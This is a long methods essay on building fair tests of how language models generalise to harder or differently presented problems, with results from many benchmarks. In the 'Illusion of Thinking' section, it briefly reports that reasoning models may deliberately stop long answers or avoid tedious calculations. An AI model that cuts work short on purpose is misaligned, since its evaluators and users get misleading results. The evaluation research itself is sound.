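A representation split keeps the problem the same and changes how the question presents it. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used planning problems in which some steps can happen at the same time. Suppose boiling water takes 10 minutes, chopping vegetables takes 5, and cooking takes 20 but can start only when both are done. The shortest possible time is 10 + 20 = 30 minutes, the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in order.

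Lin and colleagues wrote the same problems in three forms:

- **Natural language.** The question describes the steps, their durations and their order in ordinary sentences.
- **Graph.** The question lists which steps follow which, with a separate list of durations, and asks for the longest path.
- **Code.** The question gives a Python function that finds the longest path, together with its input, and asks what the function returns.

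They trained models of several sizes on one form at a time, using 1,364 problems, and tested each model on 225 problems in all three forms. They also compared four training methods, three based on example answers and one on reinforcement learning. The models improved on the form they had trained on, but often did much worse on the other two. Larger models showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning gave the best scores on the trained form, but lost much of that advantage on the others.

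The three forms contain the same plan, but the code version converts all times to minutes and spells out the method, while the natural-language version leaves both to the model. A model that learned from code may therefore fail on natural language because it misreads "1 hour", even if it can find the longest path. Adding a natural-language version with all times in minutes could test this.

If the same plan appears in training as code and in the test as words, the model may recognise the numbers and recall the answer. To prevent this, the researcher should split the underlying plans into training and test sets before writing each one in all three forms.

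Some practice in the new form can make the earlier training useful. Lin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a total of 80 reinforcement learning steps and tested it on natural-language problems.

| Training | Accuracy on natural language |
|---|---|
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on natural language | 78.2% |
| 80 steps on natural language | 69.8% |
| 40 steps on natural language, then 40 on graphs | 43.1% |

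The first model did better than the second with half as much training on the tested form, so it must have learned something from the graphs that carried over. A test immediately after the graph training would not have shown this. But the final test is ID for the natural-language part of the training, so it measures how quickly the model adapts to a new form, not whether it generalises to an unseen one.

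### New task types

The strongest change is to leave whole task types out of training, as *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* does with Reasoning Gym. But task names are a poor guide to how different two tasks are. For example, a model trained on prime factorisation has already practised most of what it needs to count the primes in a range.

*StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out a general method from a few examples, and it has hold-outs of several sizes. It keeps 44 of 108 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection, and leaves out tasks without a clear correct answer, tasks that rely mainly on outside knowledge and tasks without a rule that a few examples could reveal. The ID test set uses new examples of trained subtasks, and the OOD test set uses tasks that differ from the training tasks in source, format or required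 ability.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe three sizes of hold-out in this benchmark and measure how far each is from the training tasks in two ways. The first measure compares the abilities the tasks require, with 1 meaning identical sets and 0 meaning none in common. For the second, they trained a small neural network to predict a model's accuracy on a task from its accuracy on the ID tasks. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in accuracy that these predictions explain.

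| Left out of training | Shared abilities | R² | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the test examples (ID) | – | 0.91 | 3.1 points |
| 28 subtasks | 0.74 | 0.68 | 6.2 points |
| 19 tasks | 0.51 | 0.38 | 9.4 points |
| 7 categories | 0.29 | 0.15 | 12.8 points |

As the hold-out gets larger, accuracy on familiar tasks becomes a much worse predictor of accuracy on new ones. These predictions are for a model that had not trained on the benchmark, so they measure how different the tasks are, not how well training carries over. Researchers can use them to check whether a hold-out meant to be stronger is further from the training data.

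Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to write a general strategy from three examples. An untrained copy of the model then applied the strategy to new questions. The table compares this method with two untrained versions. The ID and OOD scores cover different tasks, as do the averages for the DeepMind dataset, so the generalisation gap can be misleading.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
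|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly from the examples | 29.3% | 53.3% |
| Untrained, writes a strategy first | 30.0% | 38.3% |
| Trained to write strategies | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The trained model's generalisation gap of only 1.7 points overstates how well its gains transferred to new tasks, because the OOD tasks were easier for this model from the start. Compared with answering directly, accuracy rose by 35 points on ID tasks and 10 points on OOD tasks. Compared with the same two-step method before training, the gains were 35 and 25 points. The second comparison isolates the effect of training and suggests that about 70 per cent of the improvement on ID tasks carried over to OOD tasks.

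## Making easy and hard levels comparable

Suppose a model scores 95 per cent on word problems with up to five steps, the range it trained on, and 60 per cent on problems with ten. The drop counts as a failure to generalise only if the two test sets differ in nothing but the number of steps. Harder levels often have longer questions and longer answers, and at some levels the answers are easier to guess. A generator may also produce questions that have no answer. Any of these can change the score even if the model follows the procedure equally well at both levels.

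### Guessing and uneven answers

A model that cannot solve a question may still get it right by luck. How often that happens depends on the number of possible answers and on how evenly the generator spreads its questions over them.

Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on their iGSM word problems, giving each model five worked examples. They switched the arithmetic from modulo 23 to modulo 5 so that calculation errors would not affect the result. With only five possible answers, random guessing would score 20 per cent, but always answering 0 scores about 32 per cent. Multiplication probably explains much of the difference, because a product is 0 modulo 5 whenever either factor is. With two random factors, that happens 1 − (4/5)² = 36 per cent of the time.

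A correction for chance estimates how many questions the model really solved. Suppose it solves a share s of them and gets a share c of the rest right by guessing. Then

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × c, so s = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c).

If guessing gives an accuracy of c = 0.32, a measured accuracy of 66 per cent is corrected to (0.66 − 0.32) / 0.68 = 50 per cent. The correction matters most when c differs between levels. If guessing scores 20 per cent at an easy level and 32 per cent at a hard one, a model that solves half the questions at each level and guesses the rest will score 60 and 66 per cent, and seem to do better on the harder questions.

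The formula assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses with accuracy c. The parity models of Anil and colleagues, which gave the same answer to every string with far more ones than zeros, break this assumption and can score well below chance. The correction also magnifies noise. Ye and colleagues used 30 problems per level, so a score near 32 per cent has a standard error of 8.5 points, and dividing by 0.68 raises that to 12.5 points.

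It is better to use tasks where guessing rarely works. In the sequence generator, no answer is correct for more than 3 of the 171 settings at any level, so always giving the most common answer would score less than 2 per cent. Checking the working also helps. Ye and colleagues did this for their own models but not for the GPT-4 models.

Per-character scores also need a baseline. Zaremba and Sutskever scored their program-reading networks one output character at a time. There are 12 possible characters (ten digits, a minus sign and an end mark), so a random guess is right about 8.3 per cent of the time. They also found that the digit 1 came first in 20.3 per cent of the outputs of 10,000 programs at length 4 and nesting 1, partly because any five-digit sum of two four-digit numbers starts with 1. The networks scored far above this rate, so the bias cannot explain their success. The bias was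 weaker at higher levels, however, so guessing would help slightly more on easy programs than on hard ones.

### Longer answers

Under exact matching, one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each digit right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets 96 per cent of two-digit answers right but only 82 per cent of ten-digit ones. Per-character scores hide this effect, especially as Zaremba and Sutskever gave the network the correct earlier characters before each prediction. If errors were independent, a network that is right on 90 per cent of characters would produce all of 12184 and its end mark only about 53 per cent of the time.

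Answer length often rises with difficulty. The largest answer in the sequence generator is 45 at p = 1, 279 at p = 2 and 1,089 at p = 3. Sun and colleagues define the level of several OMEGA families, including greatest common divisors and prime factorisation, as the base-10 logarithm of the answer. This is roughly the answer's number of digits, so a higher level in those families means a longer answer by definition.

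A researcher can test for this by comparing easy and hard questions whose answers have the same number of digits. If the gap between levels disappears, answer length probably explains it. If the levels share no answer lengths, the researcher can ask the model to copy numbers as long as the answers, to measure how many errors come from writing the digits alone.

The remedy is to give every level the same distribution of answers. Arithmetic modulo 23 does roughly this for iGSM. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, do it without modular arithmetic. Their task multiplies and then adds, like the sequence generator, but with new numbers at each step. They choose these numbers so that every value stays between −9 and 9. One example starts at 2 and has four steps:

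| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 9 − 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 × 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 × 1 + 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 × 3 − 9 | 9 |

Raju and Netrapalli ask for the whole chain, so the output still gets longer with each step. Asking only for the last value keeps the output length constant but creates a shortcut, because step 2 multiplies by 0 and a solver can ignore everything before it.

A small change to the generator removes this shortcut. At each step, the generator first picks the next value uniformly from the whole numbers −9 to 9. It then picks a nonzero multiplier for which the number to add also lies between −9 and 9. At least one such multiplier always exists, because either 1 or −1 will work. The final answer is then equally likely to be any of 19 values for any chain length, so a constant guess scores about 5 per cent.

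A model that reads only the last step can do better than that. If the step is "multiply by 3, then subtract 9", the answer must be a multiple of 3 between −9 and 9, which leaves seven possibilities. If the generator also draws the starting value evenly, this advantage is the same for every chain length, so it cannot create a gap between levels.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about whether hard levels were fair began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave puzzles to models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used 25 samples per level. For the Claude and DeepSeek models, they allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a few digits. There were four puzzles:

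- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Two groups of n checkers swap places on a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** A boat must carry n actors and their n agents across a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
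- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Accuracy fell as n rose, then collapsed to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Beyond that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were mostly far from the output limit. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

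*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests because the full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi does not fit in the output. It estimates about 10 tokens per move. *Lost in Context* (2026), which writes each move as a sentence, estimates about 13 tokens for most models and 25 for Claude models. The table shows what these estimates imply.

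| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Tokens at 25 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 6,375 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 25,575 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 102,375 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 204,775 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 819,175 |

No model could list the 32,767 moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi within a limit of 64,000 tokens, so a score of zero there doesn't measure reasoning. But the limit cannot explain a collapse in accuracy at eight disks, which need only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models deliberately cut long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Sun and colleagues attribute some low scores on hard mathematics problems to models avoiding tedious calculations.

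Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry out thousands of moves without a mistake, as the original test required.

The objection about River Crossing is stronger. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but the original study included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure.

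In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They still defend their main finding, because the models' first wrong move usually came early. In Tower of Hanoi, it came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten disks. In River Crossing, most models failed with just three pairs, which need 11 moves.

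### What later tests found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each output short, the study asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so output length does not fully explain the failures.

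When River Crossing was restricted to solvable puzzles, the model handled up to 100 pairs with a boat that held four. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor difficulty parameter unless the boat size is fixed. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for two with up to three pairs and a boat for three with more pairs, so their levels varied both the number of pairs and the boat size.

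Raju and Netrapalli separated the number of moves from the size of the puzzle. They always used ten disks, gave the model a simple method for finding each move, and asked only for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. They explain the collapse by small errors that add up until they push the model to a wrong token. Their formula has two fitted numbers, a noise rate r and the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When there are two ways, it reduces to

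accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²)).

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is about 98 per cent at 50 moves, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200. The method and the noise rate are the same at every length, even though the drop looks like a sudden failure of reasoning. The formula fitted most of the eight tasks tested but not Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths.

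If small errors are the cause, correcting them along the way should prevent the collapse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate model call for each move and took repeated votes until one answer led by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes, the right answer wins with probability

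1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, a vote fails about once in 96 million moves, so the whole solution has about a 99 per cent chance of being correct. But this is a different test from asking one model for the full solution, because a program splits the task into steps and passes the position between calls.

Voting works less well on Checker Jumping. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) also gave models the solution method and asked for one move per call. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on any Tower of Hanoi move was at most 8 per cent. In Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it was wrong more than half the time on a few moves, and more votes did not correct these errors. Different models failed on largely different moves. A longer puzzle can therefore be harder because it includes one hard position, not because it has more moves.

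Together, these tests suggest that the collapse in Tower of Hanoi was real but came mostly from errors in carrying out the moves rather than from losing the method. The original levels could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Leaving room for the answer

A test for output limits starts by counting the tokens in the shortest complete answer at each level. Each model needs its own count because the number of tokens per move can vary. *Lost in Context* chose 12 disks as its hardest level so that the answer would fit. At 13 tokens per move, the answer takes about 53,000 tokens and fits every limit the paper lists. At 25 tokens per move, it takes about 102,000, more than the 64,000 allowed for the Claude models.

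The model's reasoning may also count towards the token limit. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on problems such as finding the more common symbol in a list. With reasoning, the model was almost always right, and its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the list. Without reasoning, its accuracy quickly fell to the level of random guessing. A fixed token limit that is large enough for short questions can therefore be too small for long ones.

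Researchers should record whether each response ended normally or reached the output limit, and report the two groups separately. For models trained from scratch, the combined limit on input and output also matters. Ye and colleagues trained on windows of 768 or 1,024 tokens but tested with 2,048, which left room for longer solutions.

Asking for less output is another remedy, but it can introduce a shortcut. For example, a Tower of Hanoi question could ask only for move 12. In binary, 12 is 1100, and its last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. A solver who knows this rule can skip the first 11 moves.

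### Impossible and ambiguous questions

An impossible question lowers the score of even a perfect solver unless the scorer accepts "no solution". In River Crossing, a boat for two can take up to three pairs across, a boat for three up to five, and a boat for four or more any number. Most puzzles have no such simple rule, but a separate search program can check every instance before it goes into the test set.

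Ambiguous questions have several defensible answers, of which the generator stores only one. If the sequence generator showed only two terms, 2 and 5, all three levels would fit:

| Level | Rule | Next term |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Add 3 | 8 |
| p = 2 | Double, then add 1 | 11 |
| p = 3 | Triple, then subtract 1 | 14 |

All three answers are equally likely, so even a perfect solver would be right only one time in three. Three terms are enough to determine the next one if the question states that each term is p times the previous one plus q. Otherwise, a rule that uses the last two terms could also fit. For example, 2, 5, 14 continues with 41 if each term is 3 times the previous one minus 1, but with 26 if each term is the sum of the previous two plus 7.

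The fourth term removes this ambiguity. Every rule of the form a × last term + b × term before last + q that fits 2, 5, 14, 41 gives 122 next, because the differences 3, 9 and 27 triple each time, and any such rule that fits them must triple the next difference too. The same argument works for every sequence from the generator, so four terms are enough for rules that use one or two earlier terms. More complicated rules can still give other answers, so the question should state the form of the rule even when it shows four terms.

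### Question length and number format

Harder questions are often longer, and a model may do worse just because it has more text to read. Changing a loop from 4 to 40 iterations adds one character to a program, while ten more lines can add hundreds. To measure the effect of length alone, a researcher can add irrelevant sentences to easy word problems until they are as long as the hard ones, then see whether accuracy drops.

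Number format can also change between levels. Many models encode up to three digits as one token, so 999 is one token and 1000 is two. In the sequence generator, only four of the 171 settings at p = 3 have four-digit answers, so a researcher can leave them out without losing much. When larger numbers are unavoidable, a researcher can also test the same questions with spaces between the digits to see how much the format matters.

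How a model writes numbers can greatly affect its accuracy. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write numbers as polynomials before multiplying them. For example, 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels each digit with its place value. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

### Checks before scoring a model

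These checks need only the generator, a separate solver and each model's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). They apply to every level, including those used in training.

1. Solve every instance with a program that does not share the generator's code. Remove instances with no answer, unless "no solution" is an accepted answer, and those with several answers that the scorer would not accept.
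2. Find the commonest answer and its share of the questions. Use this share as the baseline for guessing.
3. Compare the lengths of questions and answers across levels, in tokens as well as digits.
4. Count the tokens in the shortest complete answer, add room for reasoning, and check that the total fits every model's limit.
5. List every generator setting that differs from the level below, and test the changes separately if there are several.
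6. Score a few simple programs that cannot solve the task, such as one that reads only the last step. If their scores change between levels, the levels are not yet comparable.

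## What counts as out-of-distribution for a pretrained model

The training region is easy to state for a small model that learns only from a generator. Most language models, however, first learn to predict web text (pretraining) and then train on the generator's questions (fine-tuning). If fine-tuning covers the sequence generator at p = 1 to 3, then p = 4 is outside the fine-tuning data, but the sequence 2, 7, 27, 107 may still have appeared on a homework page in the pretraining data.

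*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), which generates questions about 30 textbook algorithms, argues that fully OOD data are hard to construct for models pretrained on large amounts of web text. Ye and colleagues trained their word-problem models from scratch because nobody knows how many math problems that text contains or how they are structured, and a pretrained model may have seen a test question with different numbers.

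Researchers have several ways to deal with this, and each leaves a different possibility open.

| Approach | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | The whole training region | Whether large pretrained models behave the same way |
| Define ID and OOD by the fine-tuning data | Which levels fine-tuning covered | Practice on the other levels during pretraining |
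| Also score the model before fine-tuning | How much fine-tuning changed accuracy at each level | Earlier practice that only helps after fine-tuning |
| Use easy and hard questions as stand-ins | Whether accuracy falls on questions that are probably rarer on the web | Whether those questions were really absent from training |
| Draw new questions for every evaluation | That the model has probably not seen these exact questions | Practice on the same levels and templates |

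### Training from scratch or splitting by fine-tuning data

Researchers who train from scratch usually have to use a small model. Ye and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4.

CLRS-Text instead defines ID and OOD relative to chosen training sizes. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on all 30 algorithms at selected input sizes. For insertion sort, for example, the model had to write out the list after each step. They then tested it on every size up to 64 that fit within its input limit, including sizes between and above the trained ones. The model barely extrapolated. A variant that numbers the positions in its input randomly did better, but its advantage faded quickly beyond the trained sizes.

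Under this definition, a failure is easier to interpret than a success. Pretraining may have included examples of the larger sizes, so if accuracy still collapses on them, fine-tuning did not teach a method that extends to those sizes. If accuracy stays high, the model may have extended what it learned in fine-tuning or relied on what it learned in pretraining.

Newly generated questions prevent one kind of false success, in which a model remembers a published test set. CLRS-Text uses five newly drawn sets of 125 questions for each size, which together give a standard error of 2 points at 50 per cent accuracy. Some fixed benchmarks, such as ArgGYM by Deveci and colleagues, come with generators, so a researcher could score a model on the fixed questions and on an equal number of new ones. At 50 per cent accuracy, a score more than about 4 points higher on the fixed set would suggest that its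 questions were in the training data.

### Scoring the model before fine-tuning

Suppose two models each score 60 per cent on ten-step word problems after fine-tuning on problems with one to five steps, but one scored 55 per cent before fine-tuning and the other 10 per cent. Only the second model, which gained 50 points rather than 5, shows much sign of having learned something from the short problems that carries over to long ones. Researchers should compare scores before and after fine-tuning at every difficulty level, using the same questions both times.

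Stojanovski and colleagues did this when they used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters on groups of Reasoning Gym tasks. After training on arithmetic tasks, the model's score on an arithmetic task left out of training rose from 89.7 to 96.0 per cent. After training on algorithmic tasks, another copy's score on geometry rose from 0.8 to 23.2 per cent. The geometry gain is much larger, but the arithmetic score had little room to rise, and its gain of 6.3 points could be partly chance because there were only 50 test problems.

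A low score before fine-tuning can also mean that the model did not know the required answer format. In the same experiments, rewards rose sharply at the start of training, partly because the models were learning this format. Showing the original model a few worked examples reduces this problem. CLRS-Text gave two examples to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that it tested without fine-tuning.

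### Easy and hard questions as stand-ins

When the training data are secret, some researchers guess which questions are likely to be in them. For *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023), Yuan, Yuan and colleagues wrote 401 arithmetic questions and divided them into easy and hard groups. The easy groups include adding numbers up to 1,000 and multiplying numbers up to 100, which the models had probably seen in training. The hard groups include very large numbers, long expressions with brackets, and logarithms. GPT-4 scored 100 per cent on the easy questions and 67 per cent on the hard, and ChatGPT scored 100 and 49 per cent. LLaMA, an open model with 65 billion parameters, scored 52 and 5 per cent.

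Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which data are in the training region, but still treat the hard questions as a test of extrapolation. Some of them test it poorly. One hard group consists of divisions of whole numbers up to 100, such as 70 ÷ 61. There are only about 10,000 such questions, and GPT-4 answered all of those in the test correctly. In another hard group, which consists of multiplications of numbers up to 100,000, GPT-4 and ChatGPT got every answer wrong. The average over the hard groups therefore mixes questions that may be familiar with questions that probably are not. It also mixes operations, so the gap between easy and hard does not measure extrapolation along any one difficulty parameter.

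### Practice on a related task

A model can also gain practice at a difficulty level from a different task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small models from scratch on a main task with only short inputs, together with one or two related tasks with longer inputs.

| Main task | Maximum length | Related task | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 16 digits | Add without carrying, and mark the carries | 32 digits |
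| Add two numbers | 16 digits | Subtract | 32 digits |
| Add two numbers | 8 digits | Multiply, showing the working | 16 digits |
| Copy a string | 16 characters | Find the character that follows a given piece of text | 32 characters |
| Reverse a string and swap upper and lower case | 16 characters | Reverse only, and swap case only | 32 characters |
| Search a maze, with backtracking | 32 points | Find the shortest path | 64 points |

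The models trained only on the main task failed on longer inputs. When training also included the related tasks, many models solved the main task at lengths that had appeared only in the related tasks. The maze result also held in reverse, with training on longer maze searches improving performance on the shortest-path task.

The first pair of related tasks shows how the skill could transfer. All numbers in the arithmetic tasks are written backwards, so 58 + 67 becomes 85 + 76. Adding without carrying gives 510, and the carries are 011. Adding these two digit by digit gives 521, which is 125 written backwards. A model that can do both related tasks on 32-digit numbers has already practised the parts of a 32-digit addition.

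Longer inputs alone did not have this effect. In a control experiment, the related task looked like addition but only required copying the first number, and the model did not learn to add longer numbers. Reversing long strings also did not help the model copy them. When transfer occurred, the tasks usually came to rely on the same attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier text to use.

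However, the transfer was unreliable. Cai and colleagues trained each setup five times with the same data but different starting weights, and the results varied considerably. In one addition experiment, they separated lengths 1–16, which the main task covered, from lengths 17–32, which only the related tasks covered, and lengths above 32, which no task covered. Accuracy was stable in the first range, fluctuated during training in the second and stayed low in the third. Counting every length above 16 as OOD would have hidden the difference between the second and third ranges.

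A training region should therefore include every task the model trained on, in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned SmolLM, a pretrained model with 360 million parameters. Before fine-tuning, it scored near zero on backwards addition, and the maze task used symbols it had never seen. They fine-tuned versions saved at different points in pretraining, from 160,000 to 2.56 million steps, and the later versions handled longer inputs better on both tasks. A near-zero score before fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that pretraining contributed nothing. Researchers can measure the contribution this way when developers publish intermediate versions of a model.

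### Public generators as training data

Generators have become a source of training data. Zeng and colleagues built generators for reinforcement learning, many of which require a model to work out the output of a programming-contest problem without running code. Reasoning Core by Sileo and colleagues also supplies data for pretraining, so even a base model may have been trained on it. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used Reasoning Gym as one of 21 reinforcement learning environments for the model of that name.

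Default settings are especially likely to be in the training data. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on five Reasoning Gym tasks, four of which use ranges that match the library's published default or easy settings. For example, the words to spell backwards have 3 to 10 letters, which overlaps with the hard setting's range of 5 to 20.

Training on a problem generator can greatly improve a model's score on problems from that generator. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning on generated logic problems, with six much stronger models that had no such training. At 28 reasoning steps, the small model scored 40 per cent. Only one of the six matched it, a Qwen model with about a hundred times as many parameters. The test had 30 questions per depth, so a score of 40 per cent has a standard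 error of about 9 points. A leaderboard based on this generator would still be misleading if only some of the models had trained on it.

The range of settings used in training may not be fixed in advance. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) runs the generator during training, and the program chooses new levels as the model improves. In one task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A level might use four numbers from 1 to 10 with targets from 20 to 100, or six numbers from 1 to 100 with targets from 100 to 1,000.

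The program gives the model several attempts at each question. If every attempt fails, the question scores 0. Otherwise, it scores the share of attempts that failed, so two correct answers out of eight give 0.75 and eight give 0. The program returns most often to levels with a high average score and makes small changes to their settings. It also replaces some of its choices with levels drawn at random from the whole permitted range.

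After such a run, the training data may well include levels harder than the starting ones. Faro and colleagues hold out a set of levels for the final test, but a held-out level can still lie between two trained ones. A true extrapolation split needs either settings outside the permitted range or a log of every level used, and outside researchers rarely have that log.

### Private settings and new rules

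One remedy is to use a public generator with parameter ranges that nobody has published. A model cannot have trained on that exact configuration, but it may have trained on a wider range that contains it. The questions also keep their usual wording and templates. Moving far beyond the published ranges makes overlap less likely, but it can lower the score by lengthening the answers or introducing other changes.

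A researcher can check for exposure by comparing a model's scores on a public setting and a private one that should be equally hard. To check that the two are equally hard, the researcher can test an older model whose training data predate the generator. If the older model scores 50 per cent on both settings, but a newer model scores 90 per cent on the public setting and 60 per cent on the private one, the newer model was probably trained on examples from the public setting. Similar scores from the newer model on both settings do not rule out such training, because its benefits may extend to the private setting.

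A stronger remedy is to write a new rule and state it in the question. For example, the rule could multiply the previous term by 3, subtract 1 and reverse the digits of the result. Starting from 2, the sequence is 2, 5, 41, 221, and the next term is 266, because 3 × 221 − 1 = 662. A model is unlikely to have trained on this rule, but it has surely seen multiplication and reversed digits, so the question tests a new combination of familiar operations.

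New generators also need the same checks for wrong answers and ambiguous questions as public ones. They stop being a test of unfamiliar rules once their questions or code enter training data. Keeping the code private delays this, but prevents other researchers from checking it for errors.

### Scores on hard settings

Published scores on Reasoning Gym's hard settings date from 2025. Of the models Stojanovski and colleagues tested, o3-mini scored highest, at 63.5 per cent, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 59.5 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40.3 per cent. Between the easy and hard settings, o3-mini's accuracy fell by 71.9 per cent on code tasks and 25.6 per cent on algorithmic ones. These models are too old for their scores to show what the strongest models could do in late 2026.

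*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent scores for another public generator, which produced 266 easier and 329 harder puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. For each puzzle, the model must give a valid solution or correctly report that none exists. The table shows results from May 2026 for six of the twelve models, with and without the ability to run Python code.

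| Model | Easier set, no code | Harder set, no code | Harder set, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0% | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.7% | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 18.5% | 70.5% |

The drop between the sets comes from filtering as well as harder settings, because Pati and colleagues kept a puzzle in the harder set only if at least one frontier model failed it. Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 candidate puzzles, and all the other models solve the same 500 of those 800. Removing the 500 leaves the model with 300 correct answers out of 500, so its score falls from 80 to 60 per cent without any puzzle getting harder. An extrapolation split should therefore keep all valid questions at each level, including those that every model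 solves.

Letting a model run code changes what the test measures. Instead of searching for a solution in its own reasoning, the model can turn the puzzle into a program and let a standard solver do the search, so a larger puzzle may need little extra work from the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended reasoning, gained 52 points this way. The models could run code up to eight times per puzzle, and Pati and colleagues estimate that a limit of four would have lowered some models' scores by up to 37 points.

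CLRS-Text turns code tools off because programs for its textbook algorithms are widely available on GitHub, so a model could reproduce one from its training data instead of carrying out the steps. Researchers who want to know whether a model can follow a procedure on longer inputs should turn code off too, and report scores with code separately.

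## Reading the scores

Researchers usually reduce the scores from a test over many difficulty levels to one ID average and one OOD average. Two models can have almost the same OOD average for different reasons.

### A score for every level

Mordig and colleagues trained small language models on word problems with one to five steps. Two of the trained models, LLaMA 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, average 44 and 42 per cent accuracy on problems with 6 to 18 steps, with every level weighted equally. The table shows their accuracy before and after training.

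| Model | ID: 1 step | ID: 3 | ID: 5 | OOD: 6 | OOD: 8 | OOD: 10 | OOD: 11–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, before | 95% | 62% | 39% | 16% | 18% | 5% | 3% |
| LLaMA, after | 98% | 98% | 90% | 87% | 71% | 60% | 27% |
| Qwen, before | 95% | 80% | 66% | 59% | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen, after | 98% | 92% | 80% | 81% | 60% | 53% | 28% |

Training raised LLaMA's OOD average by 35 points and Qwen's by only 13, because Qwen could already solve many of the longer problems. Both trained models' scores decline gradually, without a sharp drop at the cut-off. Eight of the thirteen OOD levels are in the last column, so the OOD average depends mostly on them.

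The basic report is therefore a table or curve that shows accuracy at every difficulty level, marks the training region, and includes the scores from before training.

### Training level against test level

A researcher who can train several models can also vary the training level and arrange the results in a grid. Suppose three models each train on a single value of p in the sequence generator. Each learns to multiply the last step by its own p and add the result to the last term, a shortcut that works only for that p.

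| Trained on | Tested on p = 1 | Tested on p = 2 | Tested on p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| p = 2 | 5% | 100% | 2% |
| p = 3 | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The small scores come from constant sequences, which all of these shortcuts continue correctly. A grid with high scores only on the diagonal suggests that models learn a separate rule for each level.

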